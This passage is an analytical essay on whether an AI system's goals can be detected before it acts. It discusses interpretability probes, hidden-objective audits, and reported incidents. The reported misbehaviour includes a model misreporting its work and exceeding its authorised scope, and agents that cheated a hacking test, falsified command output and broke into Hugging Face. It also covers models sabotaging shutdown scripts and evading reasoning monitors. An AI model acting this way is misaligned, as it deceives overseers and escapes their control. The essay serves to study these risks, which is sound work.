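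Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that move at the same time. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical objection because many AI agents now work alongside others, though a quantity can have a definite value even when it is too hard to calculate.

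Their last case is a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow in a grid where the only yellow thing is cheese. They argue that the environment partly fixes the mouse's goal, so nobody could find the whole goal inside the mouse. But to predict what the mouse will do in other environments, we mainly need to know the part inside it. If someone puts a yellow sponge and some white cheese in the grid, the mouse will presumably go to the sponge.

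From these cases, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The cases do show that every measure depends on choices about outcomes, environments and level of detail. But a quantity can depend on such choices and still be objective, as a car's speed is once someone has chosen what to measure it against. Rajcic and Søgaard don't think measuring goal-directedness is misguided, and they want researchers to state their assumptions and watch systems in realistic simulations.

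### Looking inside

If a system's behaviour fits too many goals, its internal states might rule some of them out. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to detect goal-directedness from those internal states. They compared two ways a policy might have arisen, for example by picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that does well on it, or by picking the policy itself at random. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it the first way divided by the probability of getting it the second way. If both origins are equally likely beforehand, a classifier that is 90% sure of the first gives a score of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

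In an experiment on language models, researchers trained copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received "sparse" training, in which the loss depended on one random token in each text, and others received "dense" training, in which it depended on every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. It still worked on copies trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies whose loss depended on ten random tokens per text between the two groups.

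This shows that the training method leaves a trace a classifier can detect, but it is much weaker evidence that the trace reflects goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera chose sparse rewards because an agent in a game has to plan far ahead to reach a rare reward. But predicting one random word of a solution doesn't obviously require more foresight than predicting every word. Even a perfect score on this kind of test would not identify the system's goal.

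In their own experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks that involved separating two clouds of artificial data points. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict each network's task from its raw weights, but neither kind did better than chance. They concluded that goals aren't directly encoded in a network, because so many different sets of weights can achieve the same goal.

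This experiment is weak evidence about whether researchers can find goals by probing the activations of large models. The small networks sorted points and had no outcome to bring about, so "goal" here means the task a network was trained on. Comparing raw weights across networks is also unusually hard. Reordering a network's hidden units, the intermediate values it computes, rearranges its list of weights without changing its output, and ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. A probe of one model's activations avoids this problem because it compares different states of the same network. The experiment is better evidence that a probe trained on one model may not work on another.

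A language model's weights may also be the wrong place to look for its goal, since the model can pursue whatever goal is in the prompt without its weights changing. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the activations of a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Using prompts that asked for a single check, such as whether a word is a palindrome, they first identified 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones) whose output seemed to represent what the model was about to do. They then tested these heads on prompts that listed two to four small tasks.

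When the researchers fed the heads' output into a separate run of the same model, the model could describe the next task in words. The descriptions were right about 60% of the time at the end of the previous line of code, and more than 90% of the time three tokens before the code for the task began. The researchers also transplanted the output from a Python program into a C++ program. The model usually started on the transplanted task and wrote it in C++. Since the two languages need different code, the heads must have carried something more general than the next few words.

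This is close to the intervention tests that *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes for finding a mechanism that both stores and stabilises information about a goal. If changing the stored information makes the behaviour change to match, that is good evidence of storage. To test stabilisation, one could disturb the information and see whether the system restores it.

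The programming model seems to restore its goal by reading the prompt again. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that it repeatedly compares the list of tasks with the code written so far, rather than carrying one fixed goal state from token to token. When they changed what a larger set of 250 attention heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time.

The activations of a large model can therefore contain a goal that researchers can read and change before the model acts on it. However, the tasks were written in the prompt, so the researchers already knew what to look for. The same method was less reliable when the model had to work out a rule from examples. Across 39 such rules, the method described the right one only 36% of the time. A goal that a model acquired in training and that nobody has written down could be even harder to find.

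### What narrows the choice

More data of the same kind helps only if the competing goals predict different actions. Ten runs can make cheese-seeking 40 times more plausible than random movement, but even ten thousand runs with yellow cheese can't show whether the mouse wants cheese or yellow things. A single run with the yellow sponge could provide more evidence on that question than all of them.

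Researchers therefore learn much more from new situations than from repeating old ones, provided they think of the right ones. They would test the mouse with a yellow sponge only if they already suspected that yellow mattered. Behaviour in a new situation can also reflect a mistaken belief instead of a goal. A mouse that runs away from the cheese may dislike cheese or may have misjudged where the smell is coming from. Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that such gaps between an agent's picture of the world and the real one strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

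Internal evidence can separate beliefs from goals, which behaviour alone can't do. If a probe shows that the mouse believes the cheese is on the left, running left is no sign that it dislikes cheese. Interventions can go further, because they can show which internal state an action depends on. Suppose researchers find a state that represents how good each dish is, and they raise its value for cake. A diner who picks the highest value will switch to cake, while one who picks the lowest or follows a fixed rule will stay with salad. Lowering the value for cake far enough should make the diner who picks the lowest switch to cake, but not the one who follows a rule.

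Many descriptions of a system's goal will still fit after all these tests, but most of the differences between them don't matter. Someone setting a mousetrap doesn't need to know whether the mouse prefers cheddar to mozzarella. The dangerous differences are between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every situation researchers can safely create, and to different behaviour only in one they can't, such as a real opportunity to take control of the company's servers.

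## Can a goal be found before the system acts on it?

Researchers have found at least one model's hidden goal before the model did any harm, but other researchers had given it that goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model to have a secret objective and asked four teams to find out what it was.

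### A planted objective

Developers often train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores answers by predicting how much people would like them. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues made up 52 such mistakes, including overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a language model on invented documents that described these mistakes as facts, then trained it to exploit some of them. They also trained it not to admit doing so.

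The model went on to exploit mistakes that it had read about but never practised exploiting. A better explanation than a set of learned habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, is that it was aiming at whatever it believed reward models like, because habits alone would not have led it to add new ones. This meets Shah's test for goal-directedness, since the goal predicted what the model would do in new circumstances.

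The four teams didn't know the objective or how the model had been trained. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke the model into revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret.

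This is a counterexample to the claim that people can learn a system's goal only after it has done something that matters. The teams did watch the model act, but only in conversations where nothing was at stake, and they had evidence that didn't come from its behaviour. Four teams are too few to show how reliable such audits are. The result suggests that access makes a big difference, although the fourth team might have failed for other reasons.

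Later work has tried to make audits easier to run and to test them on more models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers built AI agents that conduct audits. A single run of their investigating agent usually missed the planted objective, but pooling findings from many runs helped. *AuditBench* (2026) lets researchers compare auditing methods on dozens of models with hidden behaviours that direct questions don't reveal.

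In all of these tests, somebody had planted what the auditors were looking for. This made the search easier in Marks and colleagues' experiment, because the training data included documents about the mistakes the model had learned to exploit. There were no such documents for the CoinRun agent's tendency to go right, because it came from something missing in the training levels. The researchers who used probes to read the Sokoban agent's plans had a similar advantage to the auditors, because they already knew what puzzle it was solving.

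Planting the objective also gives the organisers an answer to check against. In a real audit, nobody knows whether the auditors have found the whole goal, or whether a clean result means there was nothing to find. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If auditors find such objectives three times out of four and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit should lower the developer's estimate to about 6%. If they find only one in four, it should lower the estimate to about 16%. The developer can't learn from experiments with planted objectives which detection rate applies to objectives that nobody planted.

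### The model that OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to handle complex tasks without human help. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's tests found that the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

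OpenAI therefore discovered the problem before the public could use the model. But it discovered a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and not a goal. The reported findings don't say what outcome the model was trying to bring about, and several explanations fit:

- It wanted to finish its tasks, and it treated the need for permission as one more obstacle.
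- It wanted users to rate its work highly, which would also explain why it misdescribed what it had done.
- It had no aim beyond the current step, but had practised so many tasks with nobody to ask that it never learned when to stop.

These explanations predict different behaviour. For example, a tester could tell the model that the user would much rather have an unfinished job than an unauthorised one. A model whose goal was high ratings should then stop and ask. A model whose main goal was to finish might carry on, and so might one acting from habit. The tester could distinguish those two by blocking the usual route to the result and checking whether the model looked for another.

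OpenAI didn't need to settle this before deciding to hold the model back, because knowing the disposition was enough to justify that decision. It would need to know more to fix the disposition, or to predict what the model would do in situations unlike the tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still planned to investigate what had caused the problem.

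According to Digital Trends, Jain also said it's difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is roughly what Soares would expect, because a system that gets better at overcoming obstacles may also get better at overcoming the limits people set. But more capable models don't always exceed their limits more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model in the series, reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol.

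Tests of GPT-6 Astra by the UK government's AI Security Institute were less reassuring. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards.

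Both results can be correct, because a model may stay within its limits on some tasks and in some settings but not in others. This also shows why a disposition is less useful than a goal for predicting behavior. Someone who knew only that GPT-6 Astra stayed in scope better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests would have expected the same on the institute's tests.

### Why did the agents break into Hugging Face?

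The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the other half of the retrospective claim, that a system's goal becomes clear once it has acted. Investigators had far better evidence about motives than people usually have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied the messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

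The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the hidden text for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read a paper about the test, and they believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the text.

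This false belief is important to METR's explanation. If the agents had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to break into anything, because they could already produce them. Many were also confident that their tasks were impossible, so they didn't expect to find legitimate solutions. They thought they lacked a way to satisfy the scorer. METR believes that most of the activity on the agents' message board in the day and a half before the attack went into making their cheating look legitimate. The attack grew out of these efforts, because agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would show them how the scorer worked.

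METR also looked at what the agents wrote about their reasons. It took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had AI agents tag every motive that each of them expressed:

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
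| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two most common motives overlap heavily, since at least 86 agents must have expressed both. When METR's AI agents had to choose one primary motive for each agent studied, they chose understanding or getting at the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted the records for some reason other than finding a solution. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful.

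METR's conclusion that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer is suitably cautious. METR did not have time to check the tags in detail. The AI agents that did the tagging ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that they made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. It noticed no lies in their analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and in about 7% the agents had falsified the output of some commands, though METR found only small and obvious trials of this technique.

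One reason to take the agents' written reasoning seriously is that they seem to have made little effort to disguise it, though they tried hard to fake the record of their actions. Perhaps they assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. They often wrote that they were cheating or acting outside their assigned task, which an agent trying to look innocent would not have written. But such reasoning can still leave out what caused an action, as people's accounts of their own motives often do.

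#### Helping the others

Wanting to pass the test doesn't easily explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that risked ending their own runs, to get information for the others. Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the hidden text, so they may have thought they had little to lose. But at least one agreed to end its run while it still had a very large budget for further work.

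Such an agent may have been pursuing the success of the whole group, or it may have been obeying another agent, since coordinators on the message board handed out tasks and sometimes pressured reluctant volunteers. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could also explain the behaviour. The investigation did not try to find out how training had produced it.

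There were also limits to what some agents would do to pass. More than 90% of those that had been active on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack, but one agent called it malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed the email accepted the veto. Such refusals were rare, but they count against the idea that a single goal overrode everything else.

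#### The experiment nobody ran

A new experiment would be the most direct way to decide between the motives. Researchers could put copies of the agents in the same situation, tell half of them truthfully that nobody would check how they got the hidden text, and see how many still attacked. If fooling the scorer was the main motive, most of the informed agents should submit the text and stop. If they mainly wanted to build up resources or help one another, more of them should still attack.

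METR couldn't do this with the model that ran about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and closed it to research. A critic in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* complained about this lack of access and about the narrow range of dates and questions the investigators could cover. These are fair criticisms of what OpenAI allowed, and they identify what was missing from the evidence. Even a very detailed record of what the agents did can't show what they would have done if they had known the truth about the scorer.

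The first public explanation came from OpenAI, which said in late July that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A month later, METR judged that this was a secondary motive. The two accounts agree that the agents wanted to pass and differ only about the means. Still, the more detailed investigation changed the explanation after the fact, so the agents' purpose was not obvious from the break-in itself.

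### Two explanations of shutdown resistance

A simpler case also led to disagreement. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a short series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they could finish. The models had access to the shutdown script, and some disabled it. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, which introduced the work, points out that models learn in training to get around obstacles to their objectives.

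The fuller study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish their tasks. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to interfere. The rate of sabotage differed greatly between models, and small changes to the prompt also affected it. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

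In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether a model that sabotaged its own shutdown wanted to survive. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's setup and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When the prompt stated that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, the model no longer resisted.

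This is good evidence against a strong drive to survive, which shouldn't disappear when somebody clarifies the order of two instructions, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the model recognises that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals, but doesn't find this reason compelling enough to override an explicit instruction. On this view, researchers should measure how strong the reason is, because further training on long tasks might strengthen it.

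Another commenter replied that there are two forms of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals share some intermediate aims. In the narrow form, a model resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing a particular task. In the general form, training has taught the model to preserve itself whenever it can. The commenter thought the narrow form and ordinary obedience to instructions explained everything in the experiment. The general form would be a drive, and it should also appear when the model has no task left to finish.

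Even the narrow form can be dangerous on a long task, but the two explanations call for different remedies. Here, a clear rule about priorities removed the resistance. A model with a general drive might break such a rule if the stakes were high enough.

The dispute also shows that even a large number of trials can leave the cause of a behavior unclear. Palisade ran an average of about 7,700 trials per model, enough to estimate very precisely how often a model resists a given prompt, but that rate alone doesn't explain why it resists. Google DeepMind learned more about the cause by changing a few sentences, which it could do only because the model was still available and the experiment was easy to repeat.

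### Lessons from ape language

Researchers who study animals have made similar mistakes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare current research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They recommend that research on scheming avoid these faults.

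The best-known ape in this research was Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who learned more than a hundred signs and produced strings of them that looked like sentences. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who ran the project, at first thought they were sentences. He changed his mind after studying video recordings, which showed that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Looking back at the evidence corrected the mistake only because the recordings included the teachers. Notes that listed only Nim's signs would not have revealed the copying.

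Much the same applies to an AI system's transcript. We can learn little from a quotation in which a model plots to avoid shutdown unless we also know how the testers prompted it, how many other runs they read and how often the model wrote something else. METR counted motives across 100 agents, which makes its investigation better evidence than a collection of anecdotes. But it had no comparison group and relied on AI agents to find and summarise many of its most striking stories, so the warning applies to parts of its report too.

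The comparison also has limits. One clear case of an agent breaking into a real company proves that such agents can do it, whatever its goal was, whereas the ape studies had nothing of interest left if the signs weren't language. AI researchers can also run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, change one sentence of its instructions and examine its internal activity, none of which Terrace could do. Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms are therefore mainly a reason to use these methods, not to doubt that models can have misaligned goals.

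Their point about theory is the hardest to deal with. Palisade's work had plenty of trials, clear outcomes and a range of prompts, and people still disagreed about what it meant. The researchers needed to say beforehand what a model that wants to survive would do differently from one that only wants to finish its task. Unless an experimenter works out that difference and designs a test around it, even a very precise measurement may fit both explanations.

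### Models that recognise tests

Detecting a goal in advance depends on models behaving in tests as they would in real use, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model in the series, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

A model's suspicion that it's being tested can distort the test in either direction. A model with a hidden goal might behave well until it's confident that nobody is watching. A model that believes it's in a simulation might behave worse than it otherwise would because it thinks no real person can get hurt. The AI Security Institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in its tests, but it still counted the simulated attacks as failures to follow instructions.

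A model that can tell it's being tested may act the same way whether its goal is dangerous or harmless, which makes it even harder to infer its goal from its behaviour. The objection from Müller and his co-authors, that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, is most serious here. It's less serious for methods that examine a model's training data or internal states, such as those the successful teams used in Marks and colleagues' experiment, because these don't depend only on how the model behaves.

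Another alternative to judging a model by its behaviour is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this too has become less dependable. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 model did better than its predecessor on the company's alignment tests but was harder to monitor through its written reasoning. The better score is less reassuring if it's also harder to check why the model behaved well. The later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to the report that Mowshowitz quotes.

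Less readable reasoning would also weaken explanations after the fact. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on what the agents had written about the scorer. Without that writing, investigators would have had only a list of the files the agents opened and the messages they sent. It would have been harder to tell whether the agents were looking for answers or trying to understand the scorer, because both would have involved opening many of the same files.

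## What follows for the risk from misaligned goals?

Together, the two claims give an argument against building advanced AI:

1. Capable systems will have goals.
2. Training does not settle which goals they will have.
3. Nobody can identify a system's goals before it acts on them.
4. The first serious action on a bad goal may be irreversible.
5. So building capable systems is unacceptably dangerous.

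Yudkowsky and Soares argue for something like this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they predict that a smart and persistent AI would steer towards something people would find pointless and alien, with human extinction as a side effect. They hold strong versions of most of the premises, but weaker versions can also support a case for caution.

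### How strong do the premises have to be?

Misaligned goals can pose a risk even if goals aren't inevitable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capable system has an 80% chance of having lasting goals. If it has them, there is a 50% chance that they are misaligned. If they are misaligned, there is a 50% chance that testers miss this, and if testers miss it, a 20% chance that the system does something irreversible. The overall risk is 4%. If goals were certain, it would be 5%, which is not much worse. If developers built twenty such systems with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 56%. In reality the risks wouldn't be independent, because systems built in similar ways would share faults and safeguards.

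The kind of goal a system has matters more than whether it was bound to have one. Soares's premises support only the claim that a system will have a target that lasts as long as its task. A system pursuing such a target can do damage, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but a system has more reason to seek lasting control if its goal persists after its assignments end.

The premise about training also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, training leaves the goal almost completely open, so developers would need great luck to get a good one. In the weak version, training makes some goals likelier than others but guarantees none of them. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, Yudkowsky and Soares support their view with informal polls about an imaginary offer genetically equivalent to having about 21,739 children. Half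 of the respondents wouldn't pay a dollar for it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to take the polls too seriously, and the results are mixed, since 57% of respondents in a similar poll said yes to having a thousand children they would never know. Evolution seems to have given people some interest in spreading their genes, but much less than a creature devoted to that goal would have.

Experiments with AI fit the weak version better too. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describes a system that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it steered in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. Another system learned to collect shields as protection from monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. Both systems learned something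 closely connected to their training, though not what their designers wanted.

The shield collector also shows that a misaligned goal can be harmless, since this one only wasted the system's time. The argument therefore needs another premise, missing from the list, that a substantial share of the goals training might produce would lead a capable system to do serious harm.

The premise that nobody can identify goals in advance also needs restating on each reading of "after the fact". If there is no fact about a system's goals, the premise must instead be that nobody can predict what the system would do with a real opportunity to cause harm. If only action reveals goals, the argument applies only to goals that would stay hidden in every safe test. If the tools for detecting goals are too poor, the argument supports delaying capable AI until they improve, rather than giving it up forever.

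The risk from misaligned goals depends on failures being irreversible, because otherwise people could learn from them, as they have with aircraft and medicines. OpenAI deactivated the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a serious action isn't always irreversible. Bales and colleagues list three ways AI systems might gain enough power to make one irreversible. They might become far more capable than people at tasks such as persuasion and weapons design. They might be so numerous that they could seize power by cooperating. Or people might give them power because they are useful, for example by letting them control military drones.

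With the weaker premises, the argument still supports the conclusion that developers shouldn't give capable systems dangerous powers without much better evidence about how those systems will behave, but it no longer shows that disaster is the expected result. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat such arguments as showing that a claim is plausible rather than proving it. They cite the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at above 10%, and critics who think the risk is much smaller. Whether a risk is "unacceptable" also depends on what people would gain by taking it.

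### Does the argument undermine itself?

If people can know a system's goals only after it has acted, they can't know beforehand that its goals will be bad. Someone who insists that nobody can predict an AI's goals, and then predicts that those goals will be fatal to humanity, seems to be contradicting themselves.

A risk can be unacceptable even if nobody knows whether the bad outcome will happen. For example, people shouldn't eat a wild mushroom they can't identify, because we know from experience that some are poisonous. We have no comparable experience with superhuman AI systems, so the belief that many of their possible goals are dangerous has to be justified in some other way.

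Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that people can predict some things about a system without predicting everything. For example, predicting the moves of the chess program Stockfish would require playing as well as it does, but anybody can predict that it will beat them. Similarly, they argue, as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering towards.

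A result can be predictable even when the details are unknown. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Stockfish's rating is about 3,700, while the highest human rating ever is 2,882. By the standard formula for chess ratings, that gap means Stockfish should score about 99% against the best human player in history.

But the example assumes the point in dispute. We can predict that Stockfish will win because we know it's trying to win. If we knew only that a program was very good at reaching some unspecified chess position, we could predict that it would get there, but not whether its opponent would mind. Chess players' interests are also directly opposed, whereas an AI system and the people around it might want compatible or unrelated things.

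The result also depends on the starting position. We can expect Stockfish to win from a normal one, but a competent amateur can beat it if it starts without its queen. Whether an AI system would win a conflict with people therefore depends partly on the resources it starts with, which its developers can influence. Stockfish also misjudges some positions that people find easy, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* argues that an AI could have similar blind spots and still defeat humanity.

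The chess reply therefore shows that we can know something in advance, but it doesn't establish that misaligned systems would cause harm, which the argument for risk also needs. Establishing that would require a reason to think that systems with very different goals would behave in similarly dangerous ways. The less we can learn about a particular system's goals, the more the argument depends on such a reason.

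### Would different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour?

The usual reason to expect harm from misaligned goals is instrumental convergence, the claim that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal (one that a system pursues for its own sake). *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), an early statement of this claim, argues that a harmless goal does not guarantee a harmless system. It holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro expected almost all such systems to protect their goals from modification, and he also described drives to improve themselves, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. These differ from animal drives because they come from reasoning about how to achieve some other goal.

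The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He combined it with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Together, the two ideas suggest that a superintelligent system might want something very strange but still predictably try to stay running, keep its goals and gather resources. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system that wants only to prove theorems. Such a system would benefit from money because it could hire research assistants or pay for more computers.

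The argument applies only to systems that act on final goals. If Drexler is right that capable systems can do tasks on request without having goals, such a system would have no lasting purpose to use money for. The goal must also be one that more resources would help to achieve. *But why would the AI kill us?*, which defends the view that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, includes this condition. Some goals don't meet it. For example, a system whose goal is to deliver a bottle of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by taking over the dairy industry.

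Some critics dispute individual items on the list. Bales and colleagues cite the legal scholar Peter Salib, who argues that an AI might avoid improving itself because it may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require a system to preserve its goals. Once a system abandons a goal, it no longer has that goal, so it isn't irrational for failing to take the means to it. They may be right about rationality, but their argument gives little reassurance to a developer who wants to edit a system's goals. The system still has the old goal when it decides whether to allow the change, and allowing it would usually make the old goal less likely to be achieved.

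Other critics question the reasoning behind the whole list. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin (2024) points out that the argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and doubts that existing accounts support the alarming conclusion.

### Power that is useful and power worth seeking

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to a system if it had it from the claim that it would be rational for the system to seek power. Only the second claim predicts what an AI will do. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

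Some people answer that a superintelligence could get power at little cost. Gallow, a philosopher, replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer depends on what the system wants. He seems to dismiss the answer too quickly. If a system wants only to calculate digits of π, the cost of acquiring more computers is the digits it could have calculated in the meantime. A more capable system would lose fewer digits, whether or not it disliked hard work. But the answer does depend on the system having this kind of open-ended goal.

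Gallow then asks what we should expect a rational system to do if we know nothing about its desires. He gives each possible future W a utility D(W), drawn separately at random, and assumes that the system picks the act with the highest expected utility. In a choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station and leaving it alone, random desires are equally likely to favour either.

With more options or later choices, he finds three biases:

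- **Less left to chance.** If every D(W) comes from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of σ, an act's expected utility has a standard deviation of σ√(ΣP(W)²), where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to W. This is σ for an act with one certain result and half of σ for an act with four equally likely results, because good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. The act with the certain result is therefore more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst.
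- **More choices later.** Suppose a system sees five prizes on five successive days, and taking one ends the game. The first prize is its favourite only one time in five, so it waits four times out of five.
- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose a system can keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that will make it take the first prize. Of the three possible futures, two involve keeping its desires. Each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it keeps its desires two times out of three.

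Gallow thinks these biases give only weak support to Bostrom's suggestion that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. A preference for more choices, for instance, isn't a preference for survival. Suppose a system can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a system with random desires is more likely to play. And even if a system is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both may be very unlikely.

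The result depends heavily on what counts as a random desire. Gallow draws each value independently and lets the system care about both an outcome and how it was reached. Most of the resulting desires are as arbitrary as the utility function of Shah's twitching robot, and give unrelated values to nearly identical futures. Training is unlikely to produce such a goal, because a network must treat similar situations similarly to do well on new examples. Resources would help with a simpler goal, such as "prove as many theorems as possible".

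Bales and colleagues make a related criticism of both sides. They point out that what matters is whether power would serve the goals AI systems will actually have, which may not resemble a random sample. These goals will depend on training and on what developers intend. Systems trained on long projects in which money and computing time are scarce may come to value resources more than Gallow's model predicts, while systems trained to finish small jobs quickly and stop may value them less. Gallow himself calls for empirical research on whether future systems will have desires and what those desires will be. Bales and colleagues likewise think the debates about convergence, orthogonality and whether AI will have goals are unsettled.

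Establishing the missing premise therefore requires evidence about the goals that training tends to produce, not just reasoning about goals in general. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that people can learn nothing about a system's goals until it acts.

### Harms without a misaligned goal

Even if the whole argument failed, capable AI could still be dangerous. Drexler doubts that present training gives AI systems survival drives, but he worries about selection for systems that please people. A chatbot that has learned to flatter its users because people reward flattery can encourage a bad business plan or a delusion without pursuing any aim of its own.

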